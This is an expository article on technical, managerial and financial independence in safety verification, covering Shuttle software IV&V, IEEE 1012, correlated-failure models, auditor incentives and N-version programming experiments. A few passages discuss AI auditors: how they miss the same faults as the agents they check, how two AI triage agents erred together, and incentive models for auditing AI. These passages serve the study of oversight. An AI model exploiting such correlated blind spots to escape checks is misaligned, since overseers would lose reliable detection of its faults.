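# Technical, managerial and financial independence in safety assurance

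## The three separations and what each one separates

Safety assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Organisations do it for aircraft, nuclear plants, weapons, medical devices and spacecraft, where a mistake can kill people or lose something very expensive. Developers check their own systems, often well, but they check with the same habits of thought they used in the design, and they answer to managers who control the budget and have a delivery date to meet. On critical projects the customer therefore often brings in an outside team as well, an arrangement called independent verification and validation (IV&V).

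Engineers usually distinguish three kinds of independence in safety assurance. Technical independence means the checkers think and test for themselves. Managerial independence means they answer to someone outside the development organisation, and financial independence means someone outside it controls their budget. Many teams have one of these and lack the others.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. In *The Role of Independent V&V In Upstream Software Development Processes*, Easterbrook (1996) describes verification as checking whether engineers are building the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they are building the correct system. Engineers can make verification fairly objective if they write the specification precisely enough, but validation always takes judgement about a real-world need.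 Practitioners mostly treat the two as one discipline, V&V.

Software on a Space Shuttle flight in May 1992 met its requirements but failed in use. Endeavour's crew was trying to rendezvous with an Intelsat satellite to repair it. The software that calculated the engine firings, the Lambert Targeting Routine, could not reach a solution because it held the shuttle's position and velocity at one numerical precision and the limits on the calculation at a coarser one. The crew came close to abandoning the mission before a substitute value from the ground got round the problem. The requirements had specified the precision of these variables, and IBM's programmers had followed them. An IBM engineer told a trade magazine that the software was properly coded "and therefore passed all preflight tests", a remark quoted in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software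 Development Processes* (1993).

### Origins in US defence programmes

Wallace and Fujii (1989), in *Software Verification and Validation*, trace the practice to an accident in the early 1960s, when a software error destroyed a Mariner spacecraft on board an Atlas booster. The guidance program had computed its steering commands from incorrect radar data, an error they attribute to a misused hyphen. In response, the Air Force required an independent review of the guidance equations and software for all later mission-critical launches.

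From there IV&V spread through the armed services to the Federal Aviation Administration, NASA, and the nuclear and medical industries. In 1970 the Air Force issued mandatory rules for certifying the software in its nuclear weapon systems. By 1989 the Air Force also had a document devoted to IV&V, for systems that could cause a death, a severe injury, the loss of the system or more than $550,000 of equipment damage.

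Wallace and Fujii classified checking teams by their place in the organisation. A team could be separate from the developers, or it could be part of the developers' systems engineering group, part of their quality assurance group, or based with the users. Placing a team inside the development organisation cost little but sacrificed objectivity or separate testing. A separate team would take no results from the quality assurance group and would rederive the system's algorithms from basic principles.

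### The definitions of 1993

A dispute over money led to a much fuller account of what independence consists of. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, found that IBM was doing the "independent" checks on Shuttle software it had written itself. NASA brought in another company, Intermetrics, in May 1988. Intermetrics assigned 40 people to the work at first and later 24, at about $3.2 million a year. The software programme as a whole cost around $100 million a year. The Shuttle Program Office, which managed the Shuttle and paid for the checks, then planned to end them by October 1992 because its managers thought the software was mature enough to do without them.

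NASA had meanwhile asked the National Research Council to examine the whole software process. A new committee under the computer scientist Nancy Leveson considered IV&V first and advised against the cut in July 1992. NASA took the advice and kept IV&V. The committee's final report, published in June 1993, defined independence along three dimensions in its second chapter, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*.

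| Separation | What it separates from the developers | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers themselves, their understanding of the system, and their tools | Shared blind spots: faults that both sides miss because they think or test alike |
| Managerial | The checkers' reporting line, and the choice of what to examine and how | Managers who suppress findings or steer checkers away from them |
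| Financial | Control of the checkers' budget | Work that a shortage of money cuts short, or that pressure over money bends |

For **technical independence**, the committee wanted checkers who had taken no part in developing the system but had enough background to learn it quickly. They must form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution, without influence from the developers, and use their own test and analysis tools. A second version of some tools, such as compilers and full simulations, may be impractical. The committee accepted sharing these tools, provided that the checkers first run extra tests on them so that a defect in a shared tool does not hide errors from both sides.

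New people alone are not enough. The Shuttle carried a backup flight program, which Rockwell wrote separately from IBM's primary one. Both companies worked from the same requirements and algorithms, so, as the National Research Council committee noted, the backup gave protection against slips in the coding and none against a mistake in the requirements. (A backup is redundancy, strictly speaking, and no substitute for checking, but the weakness is the same.)

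Easterbrook describes a team that did form its own understanding of what it was checking. A developer on the space station project had written the rules for recovering from faults on a communications bus in English sentences with many "and"s and "or"s. NASA's IV&V team rewrote the rules as a logic table, turned the table into a formal model and checked it with a tool. The rules prescribed more than one recovery action for a significant number of fault combinations. They worked only if the software applied them in the order they were written, and nobody had documented that. The IV&V analysts also had a policy of never letting the developers replace the original specification with these tables and models. Otherwise, the analysts would later have had to check their own work.

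On the Shuttle itself, the developer and checker were less clearly separated. Intermetrics checked the flight software and also supplied its compiler, so the developer and checker both relied on a tool the checker had made. The committee's *Executive Summary* still credited the Shuttle's IV&V contractors with good technical independence, though they had little managerial or financial independence.

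**Managerial independence** concerns whom the checkers answer to and who decides what they look at. The committee wanted responsibility for IV&V to lie outside both the contractor that builds the software and the program organisation. Although the program office is a customer, it also has a schedule to keep and costs to hold down, so it may not want every fault found. Within the overall schedule, the checkers should decide which areas to analyse, which techniques to use, when to do the work and which issues to pursue. For best effect, they should give their findings to the developers and to system management at the same time, so that neither can soften a finding before the other sees it.

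On the Shuttle, a NASA body called the Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board controlled which functions the checkers could investigate. Some time before the Endeavour flight, the board had asked Intermetrics and the developers to look for mismatches of numerical precision. Intermetrics built a tool to do this and found more than 3,400 mismatches in the primary flight software. To save money, the program office then limited the detailed follow-up to safety-critical functions, which did not include the Lambert routine. The National Research Council committee wrote that if the analysis had continued, Intermetrics "may well have discovered the Lambert error".

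This is only suggestive. Nobody can know what a longer analysis would have found, and Intermetrics classed the task as systems engineering, separate from its IV&V role. Nobody can tell which missing separation caused the problem either, because the same office both directed and funded the checkers.

**Financial independence** means that an organisation outside both the contractor and the program controls the IV&V budget. The committee was concerned that someone might divert the funds, so that the checkers could not finish, or use the funds to pressure them. This definition is narrower than the everyday idea of financial independence because it concerns only who can cut or redirect the money, not who ultimately pays or whether the checkers hope for another contract. Easterbrook quotes a broader definition, under which the IV&V agent should have no stake in whether the software succeeds or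 fails.

A program office that controls the checkers' budget can limit what they examine without suppressing any findings. When the Intermetrics contract shrank from 40 people to 24, the number of functions the checkers covered fell from fifteen to six. The remaining six included guidance during ascent and entry and the main engine controller. The checkers no longer examined redundancy management or the tools for building the flight software unless the program asked.

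The managers had an argument against paying for outside checkers. By IBM's own measures, its internal checks caught about 98 percent of errors before the first release of each new version, and no error of the most severe class, which could cause the loss of the Shuttle or its crew, had ever appeared in flight. But the IV&V contractor had found seven errors of that class in the software for abort scenarios alone, and NASA chose to accept six of them as known risks. The case for paying outside checkers was therefore fairly strong, and the committee objected less to the cost being considered than to the program office making that judgment.

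### One separation without another: the Johnson Space Center safety office

The National Research Council committee's example of partial independence was the Safety, Reliability and Quality Assurance office at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, where most of the work on the Shuttle's software took place. In 1993 the office reported directly to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle program, so the committee counted it as managerially independent of the program. The committee judged that it was not financially independent, because the Shuttle Program Office funded part of its IV&V-related work.

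With that combination, a program manager could not order the office to drop a question, but could in principle leave it with too little money to ask many. The National Research Council committee documented no case of the program doing this on purpose. It did find that the office had very little capacity, remarking that assigning one civil servant to software safety allowed for little more than attending meetings. The committee did not trace the thin staffing to the program's share of the funding, so the link is plausible but unproven.

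Even the office's managerial independence was weaker than its reporting line suggests. It could not compel the development contractors to hand over information, so it did not fully control what it examined. Members of the National Research Council committee came across, by accident, three software hazard reports that a flight software manager had signed off without sending them to the control board. All three had started with one of the most severe ratings and ended with the lowest, and the committee reported that the safety office's software staff had apparently never evaluated one of them. The office also answered to the director of a centre that was heavily involved in developing the software, although the post-Challenger committee had asked for IV&V to be approved outside such centres as well as outside the program.

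### Four forms of IV&V

Leveson's committee also described the arrangements that projects commonly use. *Classical* IV&V keeps all three separations. The checkers work for an outside contractor, or sometimes for a separate part of the customer's organisation, and they report to people on the customer's side who are not directly involved in development. For its Trident submarine programme, the US Navy had one naval laboratory write the software and another check it. Customers typically use this form when a software error could kill people or make a mission fail.

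In *modified* IV&V, a prime integrator, either the customer or a company the customer hires, runs the whole project. It hires one firm to develop the software and another to check it, so the checkers take their direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers. They keep some technical and managerial independence because they belong to a separate company with its own contract. Intermetrics worked under this arrangement.

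*Internal* IV&V is done within the company that writes the software, by a team that reports to a different level of management. IBM had such a team for the Shuttle. From the customer's point of view, the team lacks true managerial and financial independence. Its remaining technical independence is vulnerable to errors of omission because it shares an environment and a corporate culture with the developers. Peer pressure can also delay reports of bad news. However, the checkers already know the system, which saves time and money.

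The last form is *embedded* IV&V, which the committee thought barely deserved the name. The checkers report to the same managers as the developers, use the same checklists and sit in the same reviews. This arrangement has none of the three separations, and any independence depends on the checkers' diligence and integrity. But embedded teams give the fastest feedback, and the Air Force told the committee that findings arrive later the further a checking team is removed from the developers.

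### The definition in IEEE Standard 1012

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, issued the first edition of its Standard 1012 on software V&V in 1986. The foreword left independence up to each project, but if an independent group did the checking, the project's V&V plan should state the criteria for keeping it independent (IEEE, 1986). The 2004 edition, published in June 2005, has an annex that defines IV&V by technical, managerial and financial independence (IEEE, 2005). The annex probably dates from the 1998 edition, since the list of changes for 2004 mentions only an addition to it.

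Much of the annex matches the 1993 chapter almost word for word, including the phrase "fresh viewpoint" and the warning about shared tools that mask errors. Roger Fujii, Wallace's 1989 co-author, chaired the IEEE working group for the 1986 and 2004 editions and sat on Leveson's committee in between. The standard probably drew directly on the report, though neither document records this.

Under managerial independence, IEEE's working group added that the checkers must be free to submit their results to program management without prior approval from the development group or direct or indirect pressure from it. Under technical independence, it exempted off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use from the extra testing. It also added a fifth form, *integrated* IV&V, in which an organisation with its own management and budget works side by side with the developers and gives up some technical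 independence for speed. The annex is "informative", so it explains the term but is not binding. Full classical IV&V becomes compulsory when a regulator or another standard requires it, which IEEE says they generally do where an error could cause loss of life or of a mission. IEEE graded the five forms as follows.

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
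| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Later editions, including IEEE (2017), extended the standard from software to whole systems and their hardware. NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's software handbook, has the same three parameters.

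IEEE's grades and the 1993 report disagree about financial independence. IEEE rated modified IV&V as financially rigorous because the prime integrator sets aside a separate budget for the checkers. Leveson's committee saw checkers who drew their funds from the same organisation as the developers, and it found little financial independence in the Shuttle's case. The committee has the stronger argument, because IEEE's own definition puts control of the budget in an organisation independent of the developer. IEEE's description of the modified form has the prime integrator doing some or all of the development, and the integrator can still cut the checkers' separate budget.

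## Models of shared mistakes and of pressure to stay silent

A checker can fail to notice a fault, or notice it and fail to report it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defines the quality of a financial audit as the joint probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. By this definition, an auditor who discovers 80% of breaches but reports only half of those is no better than one who discovers 40% and reports them all.

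Safety assurance needs two more steps. Checkers cannot find a fault in a part of the system they never examine, and a report that nobody acts on leaves the fault where it was. The chance of catching a fault is then a product of four chances:

P(caught) = P(covered) × P(found) × P(reported) × P(acted on)

In an invented example, a checking team examines the part with the fault 90% of the time, finds the fault in 60% of those cases, and reports half of the faults it finds. The developers act on 90% of its reports. They therefore act on 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.243 of the faults, or about a quarter, although nobody on the team is especially bad at the job. Technical, managerial and financial independence each mainly raise a different one of these four percentages.

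| Arrangement | Covered | Found | Reported | Acted on | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 24.3% |
| Financial separation: enough money to cover everything | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 27.0% |
| Technical separation: fresh people and tools | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36.5% |
| Managerial separation: freedom to report | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 43.7% |
| All three | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 72.9% |

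The best single change still leaves more than half of the faults in the system. Even a team that found every fault it looked for would catch only 40.5%, because it would still report only half of them. The total cannot exceed the lowest figure in the row, so strength at one step cannot make up for weakness at another. The separation that helps most depends on where the team starts, and the ranking here follows from the invented figures.

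The separations and steps correspond less closely in practice than in the table. Managers who choose what the checkers examine also affect coverage, as the Shuttle program office did when it limited the follow-up on numerical precision. Whoever controls the budget can use it to discourage reports as well as to limit the work.

The multiplication is valid because each figure is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. But raising one figure may change the others. Outside checkers might find 90% of the faults instead of 60%, but if the developers trust outsiders less and act on only 60% of their reports, the product is still 24.3%.

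*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audits of AI agents by scoring three things from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor and the audited system share technical components, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. This rule exposes a single serious weakness but understates the combined effect of several moderate ones. For example, if catching a fault requires four steps, each 70% likely to succeed once the previous ones have, only 24% of faults are caught.

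### Why separate checks miss the same faults

Developers test their own work before outside checkers see it, so the "found" step depends on how often both sides miss the same fault. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the right answer only if the misses are independent. In that case, if each side misses 40% of faults, 16% escape both. Reliability engineers use this calculation, often successfully, for hardware components that wear out separately.

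Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why multiplying failure probabilities doesn't work for software. They considered several teams that write the same program without any contact, so that a system can run all the versions and take a majority vote. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and they defined the "intensity" of an input as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. On any one input, two separately written versions fail independently. But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, and if one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

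They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplication predicts two tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26. The extra 0.01 is the variance of 0.4 and 0.6, a measure of their spread around the average. This extra term disappears only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

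For reliable software, assuming that versions fail independently can lead to a large underestimate of how often they fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, in which an average version of the program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, so adding a second version removes only about a third of the failures. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap with a spread of intensities they thought plausible. They needed 17 versions to bring the chance of a wrong majority vote below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

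This result is discouraging because it applies even to teams with no contact at all. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the teams use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other. In their model, two teams with different methods fail together less often than two with the same method, provided the methods are equally good in the relevant sense. In theory, they can even fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

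Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, moved the idea from writing programs to checking them. They considered one program, and two procedures, A and B, for finding its faults. Let a(i) be the chance that procedure A misses fault i, and b(i) the chance that B misses it. If the two procedures run separately, both miss fault i with probability a(i) × b(i). Averaging over all the faults, with common faults counting for more, gives

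P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

where E[a] and E[b] are the average miss rates. The last term, the covariance, is the average of (a(i) − E[a]) × (b(i) − E[b]). It is positive if the two procedures tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak.

In an invented example, half of the faults are easy to find and half are hard. One check misses 10% of the easy faults and 70% of the hard ones, so its average miss rate is 40%. A second check has the same average, but its weaknesses may be similar or opposite to those of the first.

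| Second check | Both miss, first half of faults | Both miss, second half | Both miss, overall | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses unrelated to the first check's | | | 16% | 0 |
| Same weaknesses | 10% × 10% = 1% | 70% × 70% = 49% | 25% | +0.09 |
| Opposite weaknesses | 10% × 70% = 7% | 70% × 10% = 7% | 7% | −0.09 |

When two checks are similar, seven in eight of the faults that get past the first are hard ones, so the second misses 62.5% of them instead of its usual 40%. Each further check of the same kind helps less. Five together miss 8.4% of the faults, and it takes six to outperform a single pair with opposite weaknesses.

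Hiring new people is therefore only a start toward technical independence. Two strangers with the same training and methods fall under the 25% case, even if they never speak. Leveson's committee demanded that checkers form their own understanding of the system and use their own tools, which makes more sense as an attempt to lower the covariance. Extra people, however many, are unlikely to catch a mistaken requirement that they all rely on, which was the weakness of the Shuttle's backup flight program.

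The formula assumes that the two sides miss a given fault independently, which is no longer true when they share a tool. Ghanem and Al-Bander handle this case with the beta-factor model from reliability engineering, in which some share of all misses has a common cause. Suppose a shared component makes both sides miss 20% of the faults, and each side independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each side then misses 40% of faults overall, and 25% escape both, as with the two similar checks above. But as the customer adds more checkers, the share of faults that escape never falls below 20%, whereas without a shared component it falls slowly towards zero.

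By the same reasoning, adding AI auditors helps only up to a limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if the misses of any two auditors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is worth more than two independent ones. They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This assumes that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds and that 90% of the misses of an AI auditor from the same model family share a cause with the agent's own. They chose both inputs, so the figure illustrates how quickly the weaknesses compound but is little evidence of how real audits perform.

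Littlewood and colleagues took some real values from an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. They gave the students two simulated signalling programs, each with eight faults of kinds the experimenters had seen at real signalling contractors. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. The experiment did not pair participants' results, so the shares of faults that escape two procedures are calculated with the formula.

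| | Multiplication predicts, for a check and a test | One check and one test | Two checks | Two tests | Covariance of check and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 23.5% | 28.2% | +0.0040 |
| Program 2 | 21.7% | 17.9% | 25.3% | 32.9% | −0.0381 |
| Both programs | 20.6% | 18.9% | 24.4% | 30.6% | −0.0168 |

In both programs, a check plus a test left fewer faults than two checks or two tests. The two procedures had different weaknesses. One fault in the second program escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers. Checkers missed 70% of the faults involving train route labels and testers missed 29%, but testers did worse on the other faults.

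These numbers are a weak basis for a general estimate. Each program had only eight faults, so one or two of them could change the sign of the covariance, and the participants were students. The experiment compared two methods but did not vary who employed the people using them. It therefore supports using a different method for the second check, but does not show whether a separate organisation using the same method would find different faults.

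Different weaknesses also don't help if the second check misses too many faults. If it misses all the easy faults and 80% of the hard ones, its covariance with the first check is negative, yet 33% of the faults escape both checks, compared with 25% when two people do the first check separately. A customer choosing outside checkers may therefore face a trade-off between those who think differently and those who know the system well.

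Covariance can also be large and positive. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents triaged the same 82,332 cases and were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of them. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 3.8% of cases. Both were wrong on 13.4%, about 3.5 times as many, so the covariance was roughly +0.096. A supervisor who reviewed only their disagreements would have missed more than half of the system's errors.

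Mathematics alone cannot determine which of these values a given pair of teams will have. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts, but one programming task cannot establish the figure for others. Outside experiments, nobody knows how hard each fault is for each team, because learning that would take many teams working on the same system. Littlewood and colleagues concluded in a 2001 review that engineers cannot assume any particular level of dependence and must measure it. They also pointed out that the results are averages over many possible teams and programs. The formula can help a customer decide what sort of second team to hire, but it cannot certify a particular team.

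### What silence is worth to a checker

The covariance formula assumes that checkers who find a fault report it. DeAngelo's other 1981 paper, *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained why a financial auditor might not, based on how audit firms compete for clients. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out the steps of the argument.

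A new auditor has to learn the client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Firms that want the client know that later years will be profitable, and they bid against each other until the first year's fee falls below the first year's cost. The winner recovers the loss in later years, when fees exceed costs. Economists call this later surplus a *quasi-rent*. It is specific to the client, so the auditor loses it if the client leaves. When the auditor discovers a breach, it has already taken the first-year loss but has not yet earned all of the surplus, so the client can put pressure on it by threatening to leave.

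The auditor's choice then comes down to a comparison. Silence pays if

(chance that reporting loses the client) × (value of future fees) > (chance of exposure) × (penalty)

where the value of future fees means the surplus over what the work costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the future fees are worth $2 million, that the client will certainly leave if the auditor reports, and that an auditor who stays silent has a 10% chance of a $10 million penalty. Reporting costs $2 million and silence costs $1 million on average, so silence pays. If the client would leave only half the time, the two sides balance, and anything that raises the chance of exposure above 20% also makes reporting the better choice.

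Outside funding reduces the left side of the comparison, which is what the auditor loses by reporting a problem. If a regulator or an insurer pays the same fee whatever the findings, and the client has no say in whether the auditor is rehired, the auditor loses no income by reporting, and even a small chance of a penalty for silence is enough to favour it. The money can still come from clients, through a common pool, as long as a client cannot choose its auditor or withhold the fee. Researchers tried an arrangement of this kind with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. By contrast, organisations that assess AI systems generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

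A manager's power over an employee's career creates the same pressure without a fee. Suppose an employee finds a fault and expects to lose a promotion worth $200,000 for reporting it. Staying silent carries a 10% chance of being found out and losing $1 million in later earnings. Reporting therefore costs $200,000 and silence costs $100,000 on average, the same two-to-one ratio as for the auditor. An outside budget does not help if the development manager still writes the employee's appraisals, and an independent chain of command does not help a contractor whose next contract depends on the client. Managerial and financial separation therefore both affect the "reported" step, and having only one can leave the pressure in place.

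The invented 10% chance of a penalty is at least not absurd. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, charged the auditor who had signed off on misrepresented accounts in 93 of 533 cases, or 17%. Those cases had already come to light, so an auditor deciding whether to stay silent should expect a lower chance of a charge. But many of the auditors probably had not known about the misrepresentation, and the rate for those who had known could be higher than 17%. A charge is also only one form of penalty, since investors can sue and other clients can leave.

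DeAngelo emphasized that an auditor caught hiding one client's breach may lose the surplus from all its other clients. That surplus serves as what she called a "collateral bond" against cheating. Suppose each client is worth $2 million, a quarter of the others would leave after a scandal, and the chance of exposure is 10%. A firm with 20 other clients would lose $10 million if exposed, an average cost of $1 million, so it gains by staying silent to keep the client. A firm with 100 others would lose $50 million, an average cost of $5 million, so it reports. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

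Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall significantly with experience of a client, which the argument needs for the surplus to exist. They also thought DeAngelo was vague about why a bigger bond should make auditors better at *discovering* breaches. That objection is fair, because the bond punishes silence about a known breach but does not directly affect skill in finding one. A firm that fears scandal may look harder, but it may also prefer not to look, since an auditor who never finds a breach cannot be caught hiding it.

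The model also treats the firm as one decision-maker. The partner who handles a large client may lose far more than the firm as a whole if that client leaves, and the firm's other clients do little to offset that partner's loss. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested whether local offices go easy on their large clients and found the reverse. Among companies that might have been in financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a warning in the audit report that they might not survive. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting estimates that give managers room to adjust profits. The paper's explanation is that auditors protect their reputations.

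This counts against the simple claim that bigger fees make auditors more likely to stay silent. It is consistent with the comparison above, because a scandal at a large client also does the auditor more damage, so both sides grow with the size of the client. The study shows that the penalty side can be larger when investors, courts and regulators are watching. The result does not carry over easily to checkers whose reports stay inside a company, because they face a much smaller chance of exposure.

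Neither side of the comparison includes conscience. Some people report faults even when doing so harms them greatly, and others stay silent when they gain nothing from it. The incentive can also affect checkers who never make the comparison. An analyst whose contract is up for renewal may sincerely come to see a doubtful finding as minor. A bigger penalty may have little effect on this analyst, who does not think they are hiding anything, whereas giving someone other than the client control of the contract removes the reason for the bias.

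Finally, removing the reasons for silence does not give anyone a reason to look for problems. Game theorists study this with *inspection games*, in which an inspector decides each time whether an inspection is worth its cost. Suppose a developer saves $1 million by skipping a safety step and pays $10 million if an inspector catches it. If inspectors come more than 10% of the time, skipping loses money, so the developer stops. The inspectors then find nothing and have no reason to keep coming. If they come less than 10% of the time, the developer skips the step and inspections become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, inspectors come 10% of the time.

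Doubling the penalty to $20 million lowers the equilibrium inspection rate to 5%, but the developer skips the step just as often, because its skipping rate depends on the inspectors' rewards. If an inspection costs them $50,000 and a catch earns them $500,000, they will inspect only if the developer skips the step at least 10% of the time, so the skipping rate settles at 10% whatever the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) extends this result, known as the "paradox of penalties", to the training of one AI system under audit by another.

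The paradox depends on inspectors being unable to commit in advance to a rate of inspection. A contract that fixes the amount of checking therefore avoids it, as long as someone can tell whether the checkers did the work properly. A flat fee from an outside funder removes the temptation to hide faults, but a checker gets the same fee for careless work. The other remedy, a supervisor with separate rewards for monitoring, can restore the commitment to inspect, but the developer may offer the supervisor a bribe to stay silent.

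## Experiments on separate teams, tools and models

Many measurements of how much separate teams' mistakes overlap come from research on *N-version programming*, the majority vote among separately written programs that Eckhardt and Lee modelled. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) promoted it as a way to make software more reliable. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever the versions agreed, so that they would not have to work out the right answers by hand. The second programmer then acts as a technically independent checker, who misses a fault whenever both versions give the same wrong output.

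### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program took up to 100 radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but not each other, and the experimenters answered questions only by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Knight and Leveson took the problem from an earlier experiment and removed the ambiguities it had exposed in the specification.

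Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of cases for each program so that the test would not remove the same faults from every version. Between May and September 1984 they ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 output values with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

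The programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate and calculated how often several would fail at once by chance:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the versions failed independently, their failure rates imply that two or more would fail together on about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. The difference is 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Two versions failed together on 551 of those inputs, three failed on 343, and eight of the 27 failed on two inputs.

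Programs written far apart still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program, which failed 936 times in all, failed on every one of those 323 inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

The programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked whether the angle at one point was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the second failed only when the first did. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of numerical analysis and geometry,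 and thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification. The acceptance test also missed ordinary slips, including a wrong array index that caused 1,297 failures in one program, which Knight and Leveson classed as an unrelated fault.

They suggested two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. Or compilers and tests may catch random slips but miss misconceptions that many people share. The second explanation would be a problem for outside checkers because they usually start after the developers have done their own testing. The remaining faults would then be the ones that outside checkers are least likely to catch.

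Separate authorship still removed roughly 94% of failures when three versions voted. The average trio failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version. Given the versions' individual failure rates, the average trio would have failed on about one input in a million if the failures had been independent.

Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result. They had tested one problem, the programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. More experience may not prevent shared faults, though. The programmer with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, shared several faults with the others.

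### The dispute with N-version programming's defenders

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted these objections and answered them one by one, with some anger.

The defenders mainly complained that the students had done a class exercise. They described N-version programming as a disciplined process with rules for isolation, documentation and testing, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous version of it would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were better than UCLA's, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs, against 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly. They conceded that Kelly may have chosen hard inputs on purpose. They had followed Avizienis's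 own published definition of N-version programming, and some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart. They also cited a 1988 study by Shimeall and Leveson, which found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that make versions fail together.

The defenders also had their own experiment, in which UCLA and Honeywell commissioned six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, again including one identical pair. Avizienis and Lyu saw this as a major disagreement with the Virginia and Irvine result. Knight and Leveson soundly replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input, and nobody had tested the UCLA programs for that. UCLA's figures also fit the idea that shared faults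 tend to survive testing, since there was one identical pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance and one among the five found after it, though these numbers are very small.

Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a group of versions as failing whenever most of its members failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. A voter gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match, and two programs that are wrong in different ways still disagree, which exposes the fault. But when the versions voted on each of the 241 values separately, the results were identical to the original ones. Each value is a yes or a no, so two versions that get the same value wrong always agree.

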